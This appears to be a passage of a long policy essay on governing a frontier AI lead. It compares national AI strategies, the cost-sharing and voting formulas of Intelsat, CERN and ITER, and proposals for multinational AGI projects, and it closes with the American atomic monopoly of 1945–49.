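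Chinese plans have called for safe and controllable AI since 2017, and the 2025 global plan supports shared methods for testing risks. Like the American texts, they set no level of capability at which developers should stop. Britain relies mainly on its AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot ban them. The EU has gone furthest, because the AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall it. But the EU does not own a leading model, and the developer could keep using the model elsewhere.

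### Secret annexes and changes of government

A public strategy has to impress voters, reassure allies, deter rivals and win money from Congress. "Dominance" may be a slogan for voters that does real harm when rivals read it. China also has a motive for talking about shared benefits, since this appeals to countries that resent American export controls. The most informative passages are probably those that are awkward for the government, such as the admission that frontier AI is poorly understood, or those that give officials precise orders.

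The plans most relevant to a large AI lead may also be secret. Biden's memorandum had a classified annex, and Trump's ordered a new one within 90 days. These annexes could include limits on AI use that officials want to hide from an enemy, or attack plans they want to hide from everyone, but outsiders can only guess what they contain.

Governments may soon drop even a sincere strategy. NSM-25 lasted about 19 months. In January 2025 Biden's officials proposed worldwide limits on access to advanced AI chips. Trump withdrew them within months and began promoting American AI abroad, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The US still wanted to lead in AI after the change of president, but it dropped the promise of equitable access. China's long-term goals have been steadier because its leadership has not changed since 2017. But Xi could abandon them without an election, and foreign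 governments might learn of it late.

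## How Intelsat, CERN and ITER divided costs, control and benefits

The American and Chinese offers to share AI don't specify who pays for what or who receives what. Governments have settled these questions in detail for other technologies. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. CERN, founded in 1954, runs particle physics experiments near Geneva. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. Their treaties contain formulas for sharing benefits, and decades of practice show the effects of those formulas.

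### Intelsat: paying and earning by use

The US could have built a satellite network alone. It had a large technical lead and plenty of money, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). COMSAT, the private company that Congress created in 1962 to represent the US, raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before any partner signed. The US invited other countries mainly for political reasons. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that reached poor countries, and it expected that the telephone monopoly AT&T would otherwise build one for rich countries only.

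The choice of owner affected the technology. AT&T's medium-altitude satellites were closer to ready and would probably have linked the US and Europe sooner, but they needed expensive ground stations. The US got Intelsat to use satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which poorer countries could reach with simpler equipment. The US had a military reason for this choice as well as a generous one, because its forces wanted simple, portable stations.

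The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the quota of each Intelsat member. Each member paid that share of an estimated $200 million. Forethought explains that negotiators based the quotas on expected telephone traffic. The US had 61%, or $122 million. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and the Vatican 0.05%, or $100,000. Anyone using the satellites paid a charge that covered running costs, wear on the satellites and a return on capital. The members received the payments for wear and the return on capital in proportion to their quotas.

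Permanent agreements replaced these terms in 1973 and tied payments to actual use:

investment share = charges the member pays for using the satellites / charges all members pay

Every March, Intelsat recalculated each member's investment share (its percentage of the capital) based on its use of the network over the previous six months, with a minimum of 0.05%. Members whose shares rose bought the difference from those whose shares fell, at a price based on the network's cost minus depreciation and debts. If that value was $500 million, a member going from 10% to 12% paid $10 million.

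Intelsat's board had to set the return on capital close to the world cost of borrowing, plus an allowance for risk. Members therefore got their money back with a fair return, but the formula was not designed to produce monopoly profits, even though Intelsat had hardly any competition for over a decade. Most of the benefit went to callers. A firm with the same lead would probably have charged more.

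### From an American majority to a 40% cap

Forethought gives the original US share of the votes as 60.1% and the lowest it could fall to as 50.5%. The treaty's annex lists 61.0%, and its quotas add up to exactly 100%. New members could take at most 17% of the total, which would cut every founder's quota to 83% of its original size and the US share to 50.6% (61.0% × 0.83). If the US had started at 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9% and would have had no guaranteed majority, so Forethought's 60.1% is probably 61.0% with two digits swapped.

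The US could carry ordinary decisions alone, provided enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, required

votes in favour ≥ the largest member's votes + 12.5

The US had 61 votes and a proposal needed 73.5, so the US needed 12.5 more from other members. Those members had 39 votes in total, so they could pass nothing without the US. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them, so the Europeans could block a proposal if they voted together. For some decisions about the first satellites, the extra votes required dropped from 12.5 to 8.5 after 60 days, which was exactly the number those three countries initially held. Europe could delay these decisions for 60 days, but needed one of the three on its side to block them after that.

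Intelsat's members reached most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought, though a small member has little reason to force a vote it knows it will lose. Abbott Washburn, who helped negotiate the permanent terms for the US, told the COMSAT History Project that the early Intelsat was "very much a creature of the United States". COMSAT both managed Intelsat and held the American quota.

The US accepted weaker terms later in exchange for control at the beginning, when Intelsat would choose its technology. The permanent treaty (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981) limited any one governor to 40% of the board's votes and split the excess equally among the others. The cap didn't apply to ownership, so a very heavy user could pay for more than 40% of the network but cast no more than 40% of the votes. A major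 decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The US could therefore block a major decision only if at least three other governors also withheld their support.

Countries that made few international calls still had little influence on the board. Kuwait complained about this during the negotiations, calculating that fewer than ten countries would hold more than two-thirds of the total if shares were based on use (*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). Under the 1964 quotas, the US and Britain alone held 69.4%. The permanent treaty gave small countries an assembly with one vote each, but it could mostly only make recommendations. Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival, divided its channels by members' needs and leased out the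 rest, under terms printed in East Germany's law gazette (*Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1972). Intersputnik remained tiny, so it had much less capacity to share under this fairer-sounding rule.

### Contracts and inventions

Intelsat bought from whoever offered the best combination of quality, price and delivery. Under the interim terms, members' quotas mattered only when bids were comparable. The permanent treaty dropped this provision and required open international tenders. American companies had the most experience, so much of the money went back to the US. In 1968, for example, COMSAT gave Hughes Aircraft the contract for the fourth generation of satellites (COMSAT, 1969).

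Under Intelsat's interim terms, members could use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites. From 1973 they could also use them royalty-free for ground stations, while any other use required a licence on fair and reasonable terms. A French company could therefore learn from work that France had helped to pay for, but could not use it royalty-free to build a competing network.

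### CERN: paying by income and publishing everything

CERN has no customers, so it cannot charge by use. Its 1953 convention bases each member's payment on national income, averaged over the latest three years with available figures:

contribution = CERN's budget × the member's national income / all members' national income

The CERN Council, made up of the member governments, can cap large payments or reduce a member's payment in special circumstances. Each member has one vote, so Germany, which now pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as countries that pay less than 1%.

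CERN pays no dividends. Its convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and forbids it to do work for military requirements. In 1993 it gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there, so anyone could build on it without a licence. No formula could have divided the software's value among CERN's members, and companies in the US, which is not a member, earned a great deal from it.

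The members do compete for CERN's industrial contracts. CERN keeps track of how well each country does with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = the country's share of contracts / its share of the budget

A country that pays 10% of CERN's budget and wins 6% of its contracts has a coefficient of 0.6. If a company from a country with a low coefficient bids within 20% of the lowest price, CERN may let it match that price and take the contract. This helps countries that win too small a share of contracts, without raising the price CERN pays.

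Under the European Space Agency's 1975 convention, each member's share of contracts should ideally equal its share of contributions, a return coefficient of 1. The agency plans its contracts to bring every member close to that ratio, a policy known as geographical return. Ministers can then tell their parliaments that the money is being spent at home, but the agency may have to split work among companies that would not have won it on merit. A coalition that ran an AI project this way might have to spread its chips and researchers over many sites for reasons unrelated to the research.

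### ITER: paying in parts

ITER's partners are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US. They signed their agreement in 2006 and fixed these shares:

| Partner | Share of construction | Share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5/11 (45.5%) | 34% |
| Japan and the US | 1/11 (9.1%) each | 13% each |
| China, India, South Korea and Russia | 1/11 (9.1%) each | 10% each |

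The EU pays five times as much as any other partner to build the ITER reactor, partly because hosting it brings jobs and contracts. Yet all seven partners have access to the project's know-how. They can use it without royalties in publicly funded fusion research, and can get licences to use it for commercial fusion on non-discriminatory terms.

 

The US, for example, pays for one-eleventh of ITER's construction but can learn from all of it, because one partner's use of know-how doesn't leave less for the others. This makes joining attractive. Leaving is difficult, because no partner could withdraw in the first ten years, and one that leaves must still pay its full share of construction.

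Partners make about 90% of their payments for ITER's construction in kind, by delivering finished parts instead of money. They agreed on a fixed value for every part in advance, and whoever delivers a part gets that credit regardless of what it cost to make, so each partner has a reason to control its costs. The arrangement also lets each government spend the money at home and train its own industry, which is why several partners often make the same kind of part. Six of the seven partners produced superconductor for one set of magnets, and Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel between them.

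The parts have to fit together, though, and ITER's central managers could not simply order a national agency to change a design or hurry. In 2006 the partners expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to start the machine in 2016. A critical management review in 2013 led the partners to give the director more authority and set up a reserve fund for design changes. Even so, some vessel sections arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned, and cooling pipes cracked. Under the schedule that ITER's managers proposed in 2024, research begins in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039, and the project costs about €5 billion more than under the previous plan. The exact total cost is unknown because the partners do not have to disclose what they spend on their parts.

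ITER's difficulties are only partly due to having its members build the parts. It is also the first machine of its kind, whereas Intelsat bought satellites of a type that had already flown. The work would have been difficult under any formula, but this one meant that governments had to negotiate over every mistake.

### The same $100 billion under three formulas

Suppose four invented countries build something that costs $100 billion and brings in $150 billion. Arden is the heaviest user and Delmar the lightest. The table compares a version of each formula, with gains and losses in billions of dollars:

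| | Share of use | Share of income | Intelsat: pay and earn by use | CERN: pay by income, results open to all | ITER: equal parts, know-how for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 55% | 40% | +27.5 | +26 | +57.5 |
| Borland | 25% | 30% | +12.5 | 0 | +12.5 |
| Corva | 15% | 20% | +7.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Delmar | 5% | 10% | +2.5 | −4 | −17.5 |
| Non-members | – | – | 0 | +30 | 0 |

In the Intelsat column, the return is money, and members divide it in the same proportions as the cost. Each member earns 50% on what it paid, so no member subsidises another. Members would also each earn 50% if they divided both cost and return by income or into equal quarters, and only the size of each stake would change.

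In the other two columns the return is knowledge, which benefits countries according to how much they can use it. Under the CERN formula, non-members are assumed to receive a fifth of the value. Arden gets 55% of the remaining $120 billion, or $66 billion, and pays $40 billion, for a gain of $26 billion. Delmar gets $6 billion and pays $10 billion. It would do better to stay out and read the published results for free, unless contracts, training or a vote made membership worthwhile. If Delmar won $10 billion in contracts and made a 10% profit on them, it would recover only $1 billion of its $4 billion loss.

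This column understates what members would gain from real science, because outsiders can often use a discovery without reducing the members' benefit. If members kept the full $150 billion and non-members' gains were additional, only Delmar would make a loss, of $2.5 billion.

Dividing the parts equally favours Arden most, because each country supplies $25 billion of parts and has access to all the know-how, but Arden can use far more of it. If Delmar's part cost $40 billion instead of $25 billion, Delmar would get no credit for the extra $15 billion, and its loss would grow to $32.5 billion. The others would also lose if the part came late. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a three-year delay would reduce the value of the return by about $20 billion, which is more than Delmar's overrun.

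Equal access to an AI model could have the same effect, because a member with many chips, engineers and businesses would gain much more from it than a member without them. A coalition that wanted equal benefits would have to share money or computing power as well as the model.

### What non-members received

Nonmembers could use Intelsat's satellites at the same rates as members for the same type of service, but they had no vote and no share of the return. Membership was open to any country in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, and grew from 11 countries to more than 100, according to COMSAT (1978). Uniform prices helped poor countries most. When competition later forced prices down on busy routes between rich countries, Intelsat had to lower them everywhere.

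That protection depended on Intelsat remaining a treaty organisation. In 2001 it became a private company, and Hecker (2005) told the US Congress in *Telecommunications* that each member received shares in proportion to its investment. Countries that had only paid for calls received none. The new company had over 200 shareholders from more than 145 countries, according to SpaceNews, but four private investors bought it in January 2005. *Communication Breakdown* recounts that countries with no other international carrier feared losing affordable connections. A small intergovernmental body remained to oversee the company's public service obligations.

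Negotiators of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea tried to give outsiders a fixed share. The convention treats deep-seabed minerals as belonging to humanity, and it set payments for companies that mined them. A company could pay 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years of production and 12% after that. At 12%, a project that sold $150 billion of metals would pay $18 billion. Alternatively, a company could pay 2% and later 4%, plus between 35% and 70% of its net proceeds, depending on the period and how profitable the mine was. The International Seabed Authority would distribute the money, with particular attention to poor countries.

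No company ever paid these rates. The US and other rich countries objected to them and to a duty to transfer mining technology, and a 1994 agreement removed both before commercial mining had begun. The US has still not joined. Supporters of the windfall clause expect companies to promise part of their future profits while those profits are still unlikely. This history is discouraging for the clause because the likely payers refused even though no payments were due yet.

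### Openness and military value

CERN publishes its results, and its founders chose a subject with few direct military uses. Satellite technology had more military uses, and Intelsat's members shared less of it. The free use of inventions did not cover launchers, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead. President Johnson's directive *NSAM 338* (1965) supported a single global network but noted that the US "may decline to make available space technology" for national security reasons. Forethought adds that US arms-export rules kept Intelsat from getting technical information about military satellites, which the armed forces built separately.

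Members of Intelsat and CERN could leave out the dangerous technology and share the rest, because neither organization's main product was also a major weapon. A coalition would find it harder to separate the military and civilian uses of a frontier model, since the same system can write business software and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Intelsat's treatment of launchers is probably a better guide than CERN's open publication to how members would handle such a model.

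Openness can also end for political reasons. CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, but Russia has remained a partner in ITER, which still needed Russian parts. Such in-kind contributions are slow and expensive, but they make a member harder to expel.

### Slow projects and safe projects

A coalition can move quickly. Intelsat's founders negotiated its first terms in two years, and its satellites reached every continent in 1969, five years after the signing. A 1967 American paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* cited Intelsat as proof that many states could develop advanced technology "efficiently and quickly". The US was then defending arrangements that suited it, but the dates support the claim. Intelsat had a dominant member, a single manager and contracts awarded on merit, all of which ITER lacks.

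Intelsat became slower relative to its rivals once private satellite companies and undersea cables appeared. Hecker reports that some members supported privatization because governments took too long to agree on business decisions. These members worried about losing customers, and Hecker gives no evidence that the extra time made anything safer.

Most of ITER's delays came from faulty parts, redesigns and disputes over money. In 2008 the US Congress cut almost all of that year's American contribution. Such delays could still give safety researchers more time, but nobody can count on them to come at the right moment, and they may let a less careful rival catch up.

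CERN offers a clearer case of restraint. In September 2008 a faulty electrical connection badly damaged its new Large Hadron Collider. After more than a year of repairs, CERN ran the machine at about half its intended energy until it could strengthen the other connections, giving up some chances of discovery. But any owner has reason to protect its own equipment, as CERN was doing. CERN also commissioned reviews, in 2003 and 2008, of the remote possibility that collisions might create dangerous black holes. The physicists who did them found no danger, mainly because cosmic rays have long caused more energetic collisions without harm. The reviews are evidence of care, though many of the reviewers worked at CERN or in the same field.

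An outside authority, the French nuclear regulator, imposed the most important safety stop at ITER. In early 2022 it refused to let ITER begin welding the vessel until the project had dealt with concerns about radiation shielding and the uneven sections. International organisations are often immune from national law, but ITER's partners had agreed in the treaty to obey French rules on nuclear safety. For that decision France was the owner in the sense used here, although it is not a separate partner in the project. The partners of an AI coalition could accept a similar regulator in the country that hosts their computers, provided they did so before the project became too valuable to stop.

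## Proposals and first agreements for multinational AI projects

Several researchers have designed multinational AI projects, often borrowing from Intelsat or CERN. The designs differ mainly in whether governments pool their efforts or buy shares in companies, and in how much power the US would give up.

### Four designs

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is the most detailed proposal and includes a draft treaty. Nine democracies would found the project: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. Its members would agree not to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations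 unless the project approved the model and could check that it would not do much to automate AI research.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Belfield mainly compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's tier reflects how much it pays and affects how much technology it receives and how soon. The partnership would begin with a pilot model. If the pilot went well, the partnership would absorb private projects by getting priority access to the best chips, without formally banning anyone.

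*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies build AGI and that people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host country would set safety rules and promise not to nationalize the companies. This is close to how the industry already works, so Bostrom sees the model partly as a reason to resist nationalization.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made the most far-reaching proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The three deliberately did not address whether governments would accept a ban on developing advanced AI elsewhere.

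| | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership | Bostrom's companies | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on use | Members, by votes weighted towards the US | The US, after consulting allies | Each company, under the host's rules | Member states together |
| Secrecy | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model | US agencies guard data centres in the US | The host can vet staff and require security | One highly secure laboratory |
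| Sharing | Profits by investment, plus 10% for cooperative countries | The US gets most, allies get some access | Dividends for shareholders, taxes mainly for the host | Equitable shares for members |
| Slowing down | A safety policy approved by two-thirds of votes | Risk assessments, and a new decision before each larger investment | The host can halt development | A ban on advanced AI elsewhere |

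### A majority member and its partners

In MacAskill's project, the US would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the training limit and do not attack members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the US could settle ordinary questions alone, as it could in the early Intelsat. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, release its weights or change the values it is trained to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

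The requirement for two-thirds of the votes might not restrain the US at first. Before the project sold any of the 23%, the US would hold 52 of the 77 points issued, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Selling shares to companies would not change this, because companies would get no votes. The US would lose its two-thirds only after other countries bought a little more than one point. If the shares reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes, other countries would have to buy about 11 points.

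To pass a major decision, the US would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of them could block it. This condition is the real protection, but MacAskill's draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. A government that signed the draft as written would have much less protection than the proposal describes.

Votes also matter little if the US can seize the data centres, half of which would be on its soil. MacAskill would therefore give every founder's leaders access to kill switches, and would split the encrypted model so that unlocking it required two-thirds of the founders. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept the switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own chips. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their shares, the eight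 founders other than the US could together destroy 22% of the chips, and the US would keep the rest.

If any founder could use the switches alone, a single mistaken government could stop the project. If each government misjudges a harmful step 16% of the time, as in the earlier example, there is a 79% chance that at least one of nine would wrongly shut the project down. Bostrom suggests electronic keys that let a group of countries, for instance two-thirds of them, halt the data centres together. With nine countries and a two-thirds threshold, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would fall below 0.1%, and the group would still approve a justified one 96% of the time. These figures assume that governments make errors independently, but allies that share intelligence would often make the same ones.

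Belfield expects the allies to have no formal vote. Consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by contributions would all risk deadlock or the US being outvoted, and Belfield doubts that the US would accept either. The allies would have "voice", the chance to raise concerns, and "exit", the right to withdraw their money, staff and chip-making equipment, so the US would have to keep most of them reasonably content.

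An ally's threat to leave is strongest while the project still needs new chips. If the US already had AGI running in American data centres, a departing ally would lose its access and take little with it. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the US excluded them from its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Some allies also depend on American protection, and Belfield accepts that this would make it hard for them to set up a rival project. Allies would do better to bargain before joining, and MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a bloc before they negotiate with the US.

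### Who would receive the gains

MacAskill would divide half of the 10% reserved for countries in good standing equally among them, and the other half by population. Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and 190 countries with 8 billion people qualified. India would get about $9 billion, or a little over $6 per person. An island state of 100,000 people would get about $264 million, or $2,640 per person. The US would get $520 billion from its 52% share, or roughly $1,500 per person, though it would also have paid for most of the project.

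Countries in good standing could also buy access to some models and trade in products made with AI. The members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty and to share newly valuable resources fairly. Outsiders could not enforce these promises against a project with superintelligent AI. The payments are easier to monitor than the promises, since a country would notice at once if the money stopped, but it would be no more able to enforce them.

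The US would gain the most from Belfield's partnership. Allies could use the model over the internet, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could receive a copy to adapt. Belfield leaves open what share poorer countries would get. Everyone bears some of the risk, which is a moral reason to include them, but Belfield observes that many international agreements look more like deals. Poorer countries might have something to trade, because misuse of AI on their territory could endanger rich countries too.

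Bostrom argues that a share market would spread the gains more widely than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If Americans shared the gains of a national project equally and foreigners got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings.

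Looking at the very rich reverses the comparison. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and shareholdings are probably more concentrated. In the American project with equal shares, no 1% of humanity could hold more than 24%. A share market would therefore include more countries but could leave a larger part of the gains with very few people. Bostrom points out that taxes and pension funds would spread some of the money further, though most of the company's own taxes would go to the host country.

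Shareholders may also have little control over the company. In Bostrom's illustration, there are shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If founders held 1% of a company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. The US might also restrict exports of the best models, in which case a foreign shareholder could receive dividends from an AI it was not allowed to use.

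### Keeping secrets among many members

Bostrom objects to a "CERN for AGI" mainly because its secrets would leak. Staff would come from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, and any of them could steal code or ideas before the project had made its AI safe. CERN does not have this problem because it publishes its results. Spies could be hard to stop even in a project limited to allies.

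Belfield acknowledges that Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. But several other atomic spies were American, so excluding the British would not have kept the secret. Belfield would put the data centres in the US under American security agencies, and notes that the allies already share very sensitive intelligence. Staff might face intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless secure rooms. These measures would probably slow research and drive some people away.

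MacAskill's split encryption would protect a stored model, but not the methods that staff know. It would protect a model less while it is in use, because the data centre has to put the parts together to run it. Belfield still seems right to rank an allied project as less secure than a national one but more secure than a company. The risk of leaks is therefore a stronger objection to an allied project for someone who would otherwise choose a national project than for someone who would leave AI to companies.

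A coalition would find it particularly hard to hide that a project exists. Members would expect to know when a large training run was due, how long it would last and how much computing it would use. Belfield suggests passing some of this information to rival states, together with edited safety results, to reassure them without giving away the technology. Secretly persuading several allies to join a surprise attack would also be difficult, so rivals would have less reason to fear one.

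### The countries left out

None of the detailed designs would make China an equal founder. Belfield would exclude it because the risk of espionage is too high. MacAskill would invite it to join later and buy shares. To make China more willing to join, he would not include Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips, as a founder. Bostrom would let Chinese investors buy shares, perhaps capped at 20% for any one country. However, the US now reviews foreign investments in sensitive companies and can block them.

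MacAskill favours democracies partly because the project might turn into a world government. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64% of people thought the military or a strong leader would govern their country well. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. Forethought also thinks bringing in every country would matter much less than preventing a single ruler from having control. The argument would be weaker if the US became authoritarian, since it would have most of the votes.

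The payments to outsiders may be too small to keep China from racing. Under the formula for countries in good standing, it would get only about 0.9% of the profits in return for giving up large training runs. That is slightly less than India would get, although India has no frontier project to give up. China could buy a larger share by joining. If it stayed out, the main deterrent would therefore have to be the threat of losing access to AI-related trade, and China has already adapted to American chip controls.

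Bostrom acknowledges that shares would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects. Shares might make them race a little less hard, and could matter more if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous. Bostrom adds that an international laboratory would not stop rival projects unless governments agreed to ban them, and he doubts that they are ready to. MAGIC depends entirely on such a ban. If China or even one large company stayed outside, MAGIC would become another competitor, with extra safety rules to follow. Bostrom accepts that states might be more willing to give up their own projects for an international laboratory than for an American company.

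### Slow decisions and deliberate pauses

MacAskill wants the project to move quickly at first. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead that would let it pause later. Even a pause of a few months could be very valuable once AI systems could do much of the safety work. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. This is a gamble, because the members would bring the danger closer and might then choose not to slow down.

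MacAskill's proposal would require members to agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, but he does not specify what danger would trigger a pause. Pausing is also not on the list of major decisions, so the US could order or refuse a pause by itself unless the safety policy required one. The project might well have more time for safety than a firm does, but American officials would decide whether to use that time, and under their current strategy, danger is a reason to stay ahead.

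Belfield's partnership would decide on a new data centre and training run every one or two years, which would give governments regular chances to stop. But that schedule would be slow for AI. Anthropic reported in June that the length of task models can complete was doubling every four months, and at that rate it would grow 64-fold in two years. Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 programme, which is notorious for delays and overruns. A partnership that ran as late could lose its lead to delays rather than to deliberate caution. Belfield answers that the allies' project would start well ahead because they control so much of the chip supply.

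Bostrom thinks that companies would move faster than any treaty organization and that new regulations would come too slowly to control AI that improves very quickly. Government officials might therefore have to meet regularly with the companies or work inside them. A single dominant company would have more room to pause than several competing ones, but Bostrom does not choose between the two arrangements.

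Wide share ownership could make a pause harder or easier. Bostrom wants politicians and other powerful people to invest so that they will oppose expropriation. The same investments would give them a reason to oppose a costly delay, just as shares changed the government's decision in the earlier example of an AI with military value. But investors around the world would also suffer in a catastrophe, and Bostrom expects their wider interests to influence the company. This would make a pause easier only if investors believed in the danger.

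MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the proposal. He now thinks that progress after AGI may be less explosive than he expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI follow its makers' intentions. Both views weaken the case for a monopoly that can pause AI development. He still tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, the main one being development by well-regulated companies.

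### What governments have set up so far

On 2 December 2026, European leaders launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Its founding countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, and the European Commission supports it. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip designer AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of AI chip time a year.

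The initiative's founders want to keep talented researchers in Europe and pursue ideas that are too long-term for investors and too expensive for universities. The laboratory is also meant to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. The initiative will be a non-profit and practise open science, and the laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

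The laboratory is far too small to take the lead by copying the leading companies. A hundred million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Five years of this would still fall short of the 10²⁷ operations at which MacAskill's project would start to restrict a single training run. Newer chips could do several times as much, but Anthropic alone has committed about $750 billion to computing. The laboratory's best chance is to find a method that needs much less computing, but under open science its rivals could use the method too.

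Two other multinational efforts date from the same year. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries, formed in July. In October, 17 countries agreed on the Kyoto Vision. Neither has produced a frontier model or holds an AI lead.

Other governments are more interested in supervising AI than in building it together. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body might restrain companies and states without owning any AI.

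No coalition has yet held a frontier lead, so predictions about how one would behave rest on these designs and on older projects such as Intelsat. The designs come from researchers, who can propose that a government must share its model or accept a kill switch without needing any government to agree. No government has yet had to decide whether to follow such a rule when breaking it would let that government keep the most powerful AI in the world.

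## What firms, states and consortia did with earlier technological leads

In 1946 the US had to decide what to do with a technological lead. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials wanted to hand them to an international authority. Companies and public research consortia have also held clear leads, in electronics and genetics.

### The American bomb, 1945–49

The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The Soviet test still surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The holder of a lead can therefore misjudge how much of it is left, even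 when it watches its rival closely.

Some American airpower theorists wanted to strike first because no defence could stop every bomber. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes one general: "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." But the US had few bombs. According to the Department of Energy, it had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In early 1947, probably none was ready to use. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

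NSC-68, a secret US policy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant. It is hard to tell whether moral or practical reasons were decisive, because the US never had both a nuclear monopoly and a large arsenal for long. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a state with a decisive strategic advantage would do. The bomb was not much use for bargaining either. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a hard line with the Soviets at first, then turned to cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations.

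The most serious plan for giving up the US monopoly on atomic bombs was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Under the plan, a UN authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread its plants among several countries, so no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. The US would hand over its bombs in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN in June, toughened it by removing the Security Council veto in atomic matters, threatening violators with swift punishment and beginning with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union proposed that the US first destroy its bombs, within three months, and that the veto stay. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the US could use its monopoly to coerce other countries.

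Each plan protected the country that proposed it if the arrangement broke down halfway. The US would have learned Soviet secrets and still had its bombs under Baruch's plan, while the Soviet plan would have left the US without bombs and Soviet scientists able to carry on in secret. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The US resumed testing seventeen days after Baruch's speech. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

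Losing the monopoly made the US hurry. A scientific advisory committee led by J. Robert Oppenheimer recommended against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead in January 1950, and the US tested one in November 1952. This fits the race models, in which a leader is less cautious when a hostile rival is close behind.

### Two secrets in cryptography

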